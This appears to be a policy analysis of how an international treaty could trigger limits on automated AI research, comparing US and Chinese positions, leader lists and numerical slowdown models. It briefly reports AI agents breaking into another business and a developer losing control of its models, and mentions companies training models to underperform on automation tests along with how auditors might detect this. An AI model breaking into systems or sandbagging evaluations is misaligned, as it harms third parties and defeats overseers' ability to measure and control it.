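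These episodes are evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI says that its pause weakened its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. But the company had strong reasons to stop, since its agents had broken into another business and could do so again. Repairing a fault takes weeks and lets work resume under better conditions. A slowdown triggered by research automation might last much longer, and the company would have to accept it while its research was going well.

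### From promises by companies to shared limits

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Like the Seoul commitments, it calls for companies to have a process but sets no common level of automation at which they must act. An auditor could still fill one gap in the existing system if the companies let it examine whether they have crossed their own thresholds.

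InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed going further, with shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

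Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its own code. Because perplexity measures what a model can do, it would track research automation only indirectly.

Agreeing on a measure would not settle what companies should do after breaching a threshold, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems (2025)* found that experts did not agree on this. They were also divided over the role of limits based on training compute, which are easy for outsiders to verify but also easy to game. Most agreed, however, that nobody should judge risk by compute alone.

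### Proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement"

Several writers want to move from company commitments to state commitments by copying the Paris Agreement. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the trade-off between wide participation and weak targets, and warns that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. It does not specify what states would pledge. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields prefer a scientific monitoring body to a treaty.

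*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a paper from the National University of Singapore, proposes a more definite structure. Its abstract calls for voluntary commitments, shared global goals and peer accountability, introduced in phases, with accommodations and technical help for developing countries. It also favours separate arrangements for separate domains, which would allow a special agreement on AI research, though the abstract does not suggest one.

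Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, gives the fullest list of duties in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. States would make commitments and strengthen them over time, as they do under the Paris Agreement, but verification would be based on nuclear arms control. The agreement would include common definitions, thresholds for closer scrutiny, compulsory incident reports, independent testing and protection against the theft of models. Political bodies could impose consequences on states that ignored their commitments, which the Paris Agreement carefully avoids.

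None of the three proposals addresses research automation. Palacio's comes closest, because an agreed level of automation could be one of her thresholds for scrutiny, but she does not name a level or say whether it should vary between states.

The Paris Agreement's greatest success was broad participation, which matters less for AI. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) observes that a few states, mainly the United States and China, control advanced AI, while countries such as India and Brazil matter far more for emissions than for AI. Perlo wants binding agreements and suggests drafting the text before the risks become concrete, so that governments have something ready to adopt. A trigger would serve that purpose well.

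### How far companies resemble states

OpenAI's willingness to pause is weak evidence that the US or Chinese government would do the same. The evidence from companies is limited and comes mostly from two American firms over a few months. Both firms answer to courts, customers and staff who can resign, and both had reason to fear new regulation if they seemed reckless. A state has no government above it, and a national laboratory might be able to keep an incident like the one at Hugging Face secret.

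Developers' habit of revising their thresholds is more likely to carry over to states, because a government facing a strategic rival would have at least as strong a motive to redefine an inconvenient limit. Under a treaty with one agreed text, the government would need other states' consent to do so, and the slow amendment rules that caused so much trouble in climate law would be an advantage. If each state wrote its own trigger, as states write their NDCs, it could change that trigger as freely as Anthropic has changed its thresholds.

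The lead clause might work better between states than between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may be so close that neither has a significant lead over the other, even if both are many months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The American government could restrain both companies at once, so neither would fall behind the other. The clause could therefore require the United States to delay even if it would not require either company to do so on its own.

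But the duty would apply only if the leader believed it was ahead. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials were convinced that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, when it actually had fewer. Under a clause like Anthropic's, that mistake would have cancelled the duty. States drafting such a rule would need agreed evidence about both the leader's and the follower's progress. The follower would have little reason to supply its share if proof that it was behind was the only thing restraining the leader.

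## A list of leading AI states: the case for and against

Negotiators could avoid measuring any state's lead by naming the leading AI states in the treaty, as the 1992 climate convention lists countries in its Annex I. A trailing state could then not change its duties by hiding how far behind it was. But the list would reflect which states led when it was written, and positions in AI can change within months.

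### What an Annex I for AI would contain

The drafters of the climate treaty took most of their list from the OECD's membership. No existing organisation would serve as well for AI, because China is not in the OECD and the G20 includes many countries without an advanced AI developer. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose the states themselves or use a numerical measure to select them.

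Computing power is probably the most practical measure for choosing which states to list. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its data set and China about 15%. ICAO's second test for aviation, which adds states from largest to smallest until they make up 90% of the total, would select only these two.

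Those shares are rough because the data set covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Chinese owners disclose little about their machines. It also counts machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share.

Other grounds for listing a state would produce longer lists. The additions below are illustrative.

| Ground for listing a state | Likely additions to the United States and China | Main difficulty |
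|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres on its territory | United Arab Emirates, Japan, some European states | Foreign companies may own or rent the machines |
| Headquarters of an advanced developer | France, Canada, South Korea | The research may happen elsewhere |
| Leading research staff on its territory | Britain | A foreign parent company may control the work |
| Control over part of the chip supply | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | The state may do little dangerous research itself |

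The state responsible for Google DeepMind would depend on how the treaty assigned companies to states. The company has its head office in London and an American owner, and it can train models in data centres in several countries. The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions where they occurred, and a similar rule for AI would make Britain responsible for research done in London. A rule based on ownership would make the United States responsible. If the two countries had different duties, the company would have a reason to move staff to the country with the lighter duties.

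A second list, like the climate convention's list of states that had to pay, would also be useful. Norway and Saudi Arabia could help fund inspectors without having to slow any research. The chip-making states could contribute in kind by reporting where their chips go.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Each gap is the time a Chinese model took to match an earlier American model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

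The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed. Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for China's best, because Alibaba and ByteDance also keep some strong models closed and any company may have better ones that it hasn't released. American companies also hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These internal models are the ones that matter for a treaty, because they do the research.

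The estimate is also almost a year old. If METR is right that Anthropic has since doubled its pace, and Chinese companies have not done the same, the lead is growing. It could equally be shrinking if Chinese companies have automated their own research without publishing figures.

US officials sometimes describe a much larger gap in chipmaking. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that they had ordered few. A country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models, because its developers can buy older chips, rent better ones abroad and use them efficiently.

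The shortage of chips could matter more for research automation than the quality of the models. By August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every human workday, and each agent needs computing power. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model but a fifth of the chips could run far fewer copies, so its lag in automation might be longer than its lag in capability.

If the two lags were the same, a Chinese company seven months behind Anthropic would reach Anthropic's August 2026 level in March 2027, with AI leading 26% of the research. A treaty that restrained only the United States would leave China free for at least that long, and for longer if the duty depended on a list that China had to agree to join.

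### Who has proposed unequal duties

China and the Group of 77 have asked for unequal treatment in AI, but mostly in the form of help. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. These governments want an AI equivalent of the climate convention's Annex II, which lists the countries that must give financial help to others. They have shown much less interest in an equivalent of Annex I, which lists the countries with stricter duties to limit their own emissions.

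The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) has a similar emphasis. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state institutes. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations and treats countries' unequal levels of development as an obstacle to consensus. It takes mainly the model of regular scientific assessment from climate governance. It comes closest to proposing a heavier duty for leading states when it encourages major economies to "take the lead" in recognising each other's safety tests, which would bind them to cooperate without slowing them down.

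Western treaty proposals more often set a single limit for everyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits of any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would conduct the audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. The threshold would apply wherever a company trains a model, so the treaty would not need a list of leading AI states to decide which projects to oversee.

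A uniform threshold can still apply to only some states in practice if it is set high enough. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A modern AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 29 days to reach the lower figure, so universities in most countries could cross it. Reaching the upper figure in the same time would take 10,000 such chips. Few states have a company that can do that, so the rest would have no duty in practice, even though the treaty exempted none of them by name.

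The states might be less equal as inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues list existing safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If the network consisted only of these bodies, Chinese companies would have to satisfy foreign auditors, while American companies would have a domestic one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would cap training, prohibit some kinds of AI research and track chips. The United States and China would lead the coalition and so have more influence than other members, but every member would face the same limits.

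Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to match it. In effect, American companies would act before their foreign rivals, but the last step requires those rivals to take part. The plan therefore gives the leaders an earlier duty without permanently excusing the followers.

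Chinese experts have been reluctant to follow. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published further essays on 30 November urging caution, and members of a Hong Kong panel rejected their calls to slow down, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought AI had already begun to improve itself, but he too preferred monitoring to a slowdown.

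These are advisers, not the government, but their remarks suggest that Beijing might accept a duty to report long before it accepted a duty to slow down. An AI treaty could therefore set one reporting rule for both countries and leave pace to a separate, harder negotiation.

### The case for heavier duties on leaders

Whoever automates AI research first will be the first to face any dangers it brings, so a duty on the leader takes effect earlier than any other duty could. If the leader's safeguards fail, even perfect rules for followers will not help.

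Restraining the leader may also slow the follower. Chinese developers learn from American research papers and products, and some may also train their models on the output of American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If Chinese developers keep up largely by copying, an American pause would leave them with less to copy. A follower that mostly does its own research would catch up. Outsiders can't tell from test scores how much of China's progress comes from copying and how much from its own research.

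The leader is also better placed to wait than anyone else. This argument resembles the climate convention's appeal to capability, except that the capability is more a matter of time than money. A company seven months ahead can use two of them for safety and remain five months ahead, while a follower that waits two months falls further behind. However, a leader that uses up its lead may not get it back, whereas a rich country that spends 1% of its income on wind farms can do the same next year.

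The remaining argument is that light duties will attract states that are not close to the frontier. Their membership matters because computing work can move to data centres in those states. AsiaOne reports that in November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The restriction shows that the US government already regards renting computing power in third countries as a way around its rules. If a treaty covered only the United States and China, both could avoid its limits in the same way. The United Arab Emirates or Malaysia could reasonably refuse to limit its own research to American levels, but agree to register large data centres and tell the treaty body who rents them.

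A list of leading states can also give those states privileges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967. They may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. India called this discriminatory, never joined and later built a bomb.

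An AI treaty could drift the same way. If it allowed only listed states to run highly automated research, under inspection, and barred other states from starting, the listed states would formally carry the heavier duty but would also own the technology. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals that try to avoid this by moving the most advanced development into a joint international laboratory. That would make being listed less valuable, although governments would still have to decide who runs the laboratory and who can use its models.

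### A dangerous system in the follower's hands

The main objection to a list is that a dangerous AI system is as dangerous in Beijing or Abu Dhabi as in California. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but each tonne adds only a little. If the United States cuts a billion tonnes and a quarter of that leaks to other countries, global emissions still fall by 750 million tonnes. If the United States stops short of building a dangerous AI system and China builds it seven months later, American restraint has only delayed it by seven months.

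Seven months could be valuable, because researchers might learn how to control the system or governments might bring the follower into the treaty. Both depend on advance planning, and Kyoto's parties had no plan for the second. An unequal duty for the leader is easiest to defend as a way of gaining time for a specific purpose.

The effect of slowing the leader also depends on the follower's safeguards. If they were better than the leader's, slowing the leader would reduce the danger even after the follower caught up. If they were worse, the treaty would have put the less careful developer in the lead. In that case, Anthropic's lead clause would release the company from its duty to delay.

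American politicians put the objection more simply. President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in November he declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent argues that the laboratories' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A treaty that restrained only Americans would face the objection the Senate raised in its 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution, which rejected limits for the United States without simultaneous commitments from developing countries.

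The objection would be stronger for AI. In 1997 the senators feared losing factories and jobs to China over many years. Their successors could argue that the country might lose a military and scientific lead before the next election, and they could cite the administration's own officials in support.

One answer from supporters of unequal duties is that American opinion is divided. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But her position is far from a majority view, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

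The duties of the two leading states need not differ much. Even the Byrd–Hagel resolution did not require identical emissions targets. If the list contained only the United States and China, the treaty would still impose unequal duties on listed and unlisted states, but an American president could tell the Senate that China had accepted the same duties as the United States. The difficulty would then be persuading China to accept a limit while it was behind. A cap on the level of automation would preserve the American lead, because both countries would reach the cap but the United States would reach it first and have longer to use what it had learned.

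### Where the climate analogy fails

Britain's coal emissions from 1880 still figure in arguments about its climate obligations, but past AI capability creates no comparable obligation. A country that led in 2026 and then fell behind would no longer be creating the greatest risk, so it would make little sense to hold it to the heaviest duty because of its history. Any lasting effect of its lead would come from the methods it published, which can't be withdrawn and help every later developer. Nobody has yet made this the basis for a treaty duty, and doing so would penalize countries for publishing their research.

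The incentives differ as well. A country that burned more coal than its neighbours got cheap electricity, but it gained no special advantage from being the first to emit a billion tonnes. A country that leads in automated AI research may gain one, because its AI systems could speed up work on their successors and so widen a small lead. Suppose the leader's research doubled in speed while the follower's did not. Each month, the leader would make two months of progress at the old pace and the follower one. A seven-month lead, measured at the old pace, would grow to thirteen months after half a year.

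If automating AI research compounds the leading state's advantage, that state gives up more by holding back than the United States would have under any climate target. Other states also gain more from its restraint, because a runaway lead is part of what they fear. The strength of this argument depends on whether automation does compound. So far, METR has found a doubling in pace at one company, with wide uncertainty about the cause.

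The main argument against a fixed list is that AI changes faster than the conditions behind the climate lists did. Annex I gained only a few small members in three decades, and governments could accept this because countries industrialise slowly. A list of AI developers from January 2023 would have left out DeepSeek and xAI, which did not yet exist. A list of states would have stayed more accurate. The United States and China would have topped it then, as they would now, although few people in 2023 would have counted the United Arab Emirates among the important hosts of computing power.

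So a list of two states might last for some years, while a longer list would need frequent revision. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include regular revision of computing thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to reset the level, and Heim and Koessler favour revision as often as every couple of months. A state could be added to the list automatically when it crossed such a threshold. Under the climate convention's rules, it would have to agree first, and a government that had just caught up with the leaders would have good reason to refuse.

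### Whether China could be a developing country in AI

China still calls itself a developing country, though it gave up future benefits from that status at the World Trade Organization in 2025. It could argue for the same status in AI. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China and a quarter of the population, or about twenty times as much computing power per person. China could add that the United States has tried for years to keep it from buying better chips. To support its case, a Chinese negotiator could quote Bessent's remark that Chinese chips are many years behind.

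The per-person argument is much weaker here than for emissions. The danger from automated research depends on what the most advanced laboratories can do, not on how many poor or middle-income people live in their countries. China's average income might justify a smaller contribution to the cost of inspections, but it has no bearing on whether a Chinese company should be allowed to cross a level that an American company may not.

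The argument about chips is harder to dismiss. In climate talks, developing countries tied their duties to receiving money and technology. For China, the obvious equivalent would be access to chips, which Washington is restricting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November restrictions on remote access. The United States would thus be asking China to accept the duties of a leading AI state while trying to keep it behind. China could answer that it will accept equal limits once it has the same access to hardware.

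An American negotiator would reply that the chip controls are a safety measure, and that selling China more chips would bring it to the danger level sooner. Both positions are coherent, which is a reason to expect a deadlock if a treaty makes China's status the issue. Other kinds of help would be less contentious. The two governments could share methods for testing models or protecting them from theft, provided these did not reveal how to build better models.

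China may not want to be classed as a state that lags in AI. Its leaders present the country as an AI power, and in 2025 they proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in which China would offer help to poorer states. A government seeking that role would find it awkward to claim it was behind, particularly if doing so meant having less say in writing the rules. China seems more likely to accept a place beside the United States and insist on identical terms.

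### What the United States and China had agreed by early December 2026

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Holding it within the trade talks put AI on an agenda that both leaders cared about, but a collapse of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, could interrupt the talks on AI.

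Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the leaders endorsed a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement used the term "artificial intelligence".

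The incident channel works partly like a trigger, since an event would lead to a duty to warn the other side, but most of the details are missing. Berkowitz found it unclear in September which incidents would count, and by 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An attack like the one on Hugging Face would test the channel, because American officials would have to decide whether to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of its models, possibly before the company understood what had happened.

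Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He did not mention limits on the pace of research.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. VOA notes that none of the written statements issued after the meeting mentioned this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would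 monitor it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders did not resolve the dispute over chips and export controls.

It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption to Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. By early December, there appeared to be no public report that the governments had held or postponed it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

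Abiri suggests that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That duty would apply to companies in both countries, which fits the pattern so far. Each government has accepted the same dialogue, the same channel and, if Bessent's account is right, the same rule on military decisions. Neither has asked the other to accept a heavier duty because of its position in the race, and they have not publicly discussed a trigger based on research automation.

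## Three trigger designs compared with numbers

If the United States and China ever negotiate a trigger for automated research, each will want to know how the treaty would change the gap between them. The small model below calculates this under simple assumptions. Its numbers illustrate how the parts of a trigger interact and are not forecasts.

### One level for both states

Two states, a leader and a follower, each make one month of progress per month, and the follower is *g* months behind. A state that crosses its trigger level slows to a fraction *s* of that speed, so it moves at half speed when *s* = 0.5 and stops when *s* = 0.

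Even *s* = 0.5 would be a severe restriction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models how long a pause in AI development can last, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. Under this assumption, a state would have to cut its research computing by three quarters to halve its pace. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would leave companies about 5% of their computing power for improving capabilities. Unrestricted companies in Gan's model use 50%, so this tenfold cut would bring *s* to about 0.32 (the square root of a tenth).

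Suppose that *g* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and both states have the same trigger level. The leader crosses it in month 0. The follower continues at full speed and reaches it in month 4, when the leader is only 2 months of full-speed progress ahead. The gap in capability has shrunk from *g* to *s·g*. From then on both states move at half speed, so the follower needs 4 months to cover that gap and still reaches every higher capability level 4 months after the leader.

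An American negotiator could therefore correctly complain that the treaty halves the lead, and a Chinese negotiator could correctly complain that it leaves China as many months behind as before.

### A lower level for the leader

A treaty that requires more of the leader could set the leader's level *k* months of progress below the follower's. Restraining the leader may also change the follower's speed from 1 to 1 + λ. λ is positive if staff and investment move from the leader to the follower, which is a form of leakage, and negative if the follower depends on copying the leader.

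When the leader crosses its level, the follower is *k* + *g* months of progress below its own. It covers that distance in (*k* + *g*)/(1 + λ) months, during which the leader advances *s*(*k* + *g*)/(1 + λ). The leader is still at least level when the follower's duty begins if

*s*(*k* + *g*)/(1 + λ) ≥ *k*.

Solving for *k* gives the largest difference between the two levels that avoids overtaking:

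*k\** = *s·g*/(1 + λ − *s*).

If 1 + λ is no greater than *s*, the slowed leader moves at least as fast as the follower, so no difference is too large.

The table uses *s* = 0.5 and leads of seven and four months. Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months. The four-month figure is Epoch AI's average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026, which is only a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries.

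| Effect of the leader's restraint on the follower | *k\** if *g* = 4 | *k\** if *g* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Slows it by a fifth (λ = −0.2) | 6.7 months | 11.7 months |
| None (λ = 0) | 4 months | 7 months |
| Speeds it up by a fifth (λ = 0.2) | 2.9 months | 5 months |

If the leader stops completely, *s* = 0 and *k\** = 0. If its level were at all lower than the follower's, the follower would pass it while it was stopped. With a common level, the follower would catch up and stop at the same point, so the leader would lose its whole advantage. A leader can stop alone only for a limited time, *g*/(1 + λ) months, so such a duty needs an end date.

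The formula also implies a limit on how much safety a lower level can provide. At *k\**, the leader reaches the follower's level *g*(1 − *s*)/(1 + λ − *s*) months later than it would have at full speed. If λ = 0, that delay is exactly *g*, however strict the slowdown, because the follower would arrive *g* months after an unrestrained leader anyway and the leader can't postpone that date alone. Any longer delay requires a duty on the follower. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion by judgement, estimating that the United States could gain about a year by itself and that an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

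### How much the follower copies

The same group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. In the model, a one-year catch-up time means *g*/(1 + λ) = 12, so λ is about −0.67 for a four-month lead and −0.33 for an eight-month lead, both well beyond the values in the table. With a six-month lead, λ would be −0.5, and a leader at half speed would move as fast as the follower.

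However, a constant λ is too simple for copying, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan splits the follower's speed into its own research, *a*, and copying, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. A halted leader then stays ahead for (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months. If a six-month lead lasts twelve months, copying must supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The follower would close the first half of the gap in about four months and need eight more for the rest. A leader that slowed instead of halting would stay ahead as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research (a fifth of full speed on these figures). At half speed (*s* = 0.5), the gap would shrink towards 2.2 months of progress but never close.

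These figures, which suggest that unequal duties are quite safe for the leader, rest on a guess. Gan takes the twelve months from the AI Futures Project and calculates the share of copying from that figure, so the 80% is not independent evidence. If Chinese laboratories do most of their own research, λ is close to zero and the slowed leader loses its lead within months.

Know-how also spreads when researchers change employers. In another post, the AI Futures Project describes companies hiring their rivals' leading researchers and questioning them about technical secrets. If a slowdown at home led American researchers to take jobs with the follower, λ could become positive. Governments can also influence λ. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls and for action against the copying of American models. In Gan's simplest case, cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by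 10% gives a halted leader about 0.6 more months.

### A fixed list

Suppose a treaty's list of restricted states includes the leader but not the follower. The follower overtakes after *g*/(1 + λ − *s*) months. With *s* = 0.5 and λ = 0, that is 8 months for a four-month lead and 14 for a seven-month lead. The follower then gains another half-month of progress every month, while the list still restrains the former leader. If governments took two years to amend the list, a follower that began four months behind would by then be eight months ahead. The former leader could reduce that lead by copying some of the follower's progress.

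A list can also name both states and give them different levels. If *g* = 4 and the leader's level is 6 months lower, the follower's duty starts in month 10, when the follower is already one month of progress ahead. Both states then move at half speed, so the treaty keeps the follower ahead.

A list would be even harder to write if the lead is already switching between the two countries. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University found the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. If that is right, *g* and *k\** are both close to zero, and only a list with the same level for both states would make sense.

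The value of a temporary lead depends on what happens after the leader finishes. In Gan's simulation, which assumes a very dangerous technology, the chance of global catastrophe is 80% if both states race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months while continuing safety research. But this result assumes the first state to reach the most advanced systems can end the danger from the other. If the follower's programme also runs to completion, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Supporters of a duty on the leader alone therefore need to explain how the leader would use its position to make the follower safe.

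### A measured test

A treaty could use a numerical measure to determine which states get the lower level. The World Internet Conference proposes assigning AI obligations by development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and cites the climate convention's CBDR principle as a precedent. Each of these criteria would sort states differently. China, for example, has a middling income but very high technological capacity. A state's share of the world's AI computing power is easier to apply. Rough 2025 estimates put the United States at about 75% and China at about 15%.

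| Cut-off, share of AI computing power | States with the lower level | Difference between the American and Chinese levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | United States | *k* |
| 10% | United States and China | None |
| 1% | Both, and probably several other hosts of large data centres | None |

Lowering the cut-off from 10% to 1% doesn't change how the trigger treats the two main rivals relative to each other, but raising it from 14% to 16% does. Without an official record like the one behind the aviation scheme's traffic test, negotiators would argue mostly about those two percentage points and whose estimate of Chinese computing power to use.

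A state near the cut-off would also have a reason to stay just below it. It could then make the last *k* months of progress before the higher level at full speed, saving *k*(1 − *s*)/*s* months. With *k* = 4 and *s* = 0.5, it would save four months, as much as an entire four-month lead. A government might rent chips abroad or postpone declaring a new data centre to gain that time.

A test of research automation itself would give companies a reason to evade it in a different way, by training their models to do badly on it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks and having AI systems search the company's records for signs of it. Negotiators could also tighten the duty in small steps, so that a state would gain little by staying below any one of them.

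Another kind of test would put the heavier duty on whichever state is ahead. The roles would switch as soon as the follower overtook, which solves the main problem with a list. But it would be better to be second than first. If two equal states switched places continually, each would spend half its time at full speed, and they would average (1 + *s*)/2, or three quarters of full speed instead of half. If inspectors checked only once a year, a state that drew level just after one check could gain six months of progress before the next.

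The effect of restraint depends on when it applies as well as which state it binds. Gan tested a ceiling on monthly risk that slowed the leader mostly near the end, when its systems were most capable. When the follower raced, the ceiling raised the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower could get close to the leader at the most dangerous stage.

### Levels that each state sets for itself

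A state that sets itself a low level loses 1 + λ − *s* months of its lead every month while the duty binds, but its rival shares the benefit of any reduction in danger. If the rival's level is higher, or the rival could raise it later, the leader can expect to lose its position within months. The leader then has a strong reason to choose a level above anything it expects to reach soon, and so does the follower, because it wants to catch up. Both states could announce their levels in good faith and never slow down. Doubt about where the danger begins makes this more likely, as it did in the laboratory games.

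The outcome can depend on the level of risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can change speed at any moment, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium. At high risk the firms hold back, and at intermediate risk either outcome is possible.

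In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always races. The leader goes past the safe level, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. Self-interest can thus produce unequal restraint without a treaty, but the leader chooses how far past the safe level to go before stopping.

In this model, keeping to the pace of safety research beats a joint race only if the annual risk of disaster exceeds the annual profit growth that the firms give up. If racing raised profits by 20% a year and safety research allowed half that speed, the risk would have to be above roughly 10% a year.

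*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a front-runner and a laggard a choice between a moratorium and a race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85. Suppose that 0.85 is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everything of value to either state, and that the two are evenly matched. If the loser gets nothing, a state gains by racing alone only if this raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than 59%. If the loser gets half the value of winning, that chance must rise above 76%. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint more attractive without changing either state's level.

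Both models suggest that a frightened government may restrain itself. But governments may disagree about the danger, and self-set levels restrain only the states that are already worried. If the leader took the danger seriously and chose a level six months below its rival's, the result would be the same as a badly designed list with *k* = 6.

### Later dates and technical help

Negotiators could stagger the starting dates instead of setting unequal levels. The leader's duty would begin when it crossed an agreed level, and the follower's would begin *d* months later, however far its own research had progressed. When the follower's duty began, the gap would be *g* − (1 + λ − *s*)*d* months of progress. The table again uses *g* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and λ = 0.

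| Start of the follower's duty after the leader's | Remaining gap in progress | How much later the follower reaches each new level |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | None | At the same time |

A delay longer than 8 months would let the follower overtake. For a seven-month lead the limit is 14 months.

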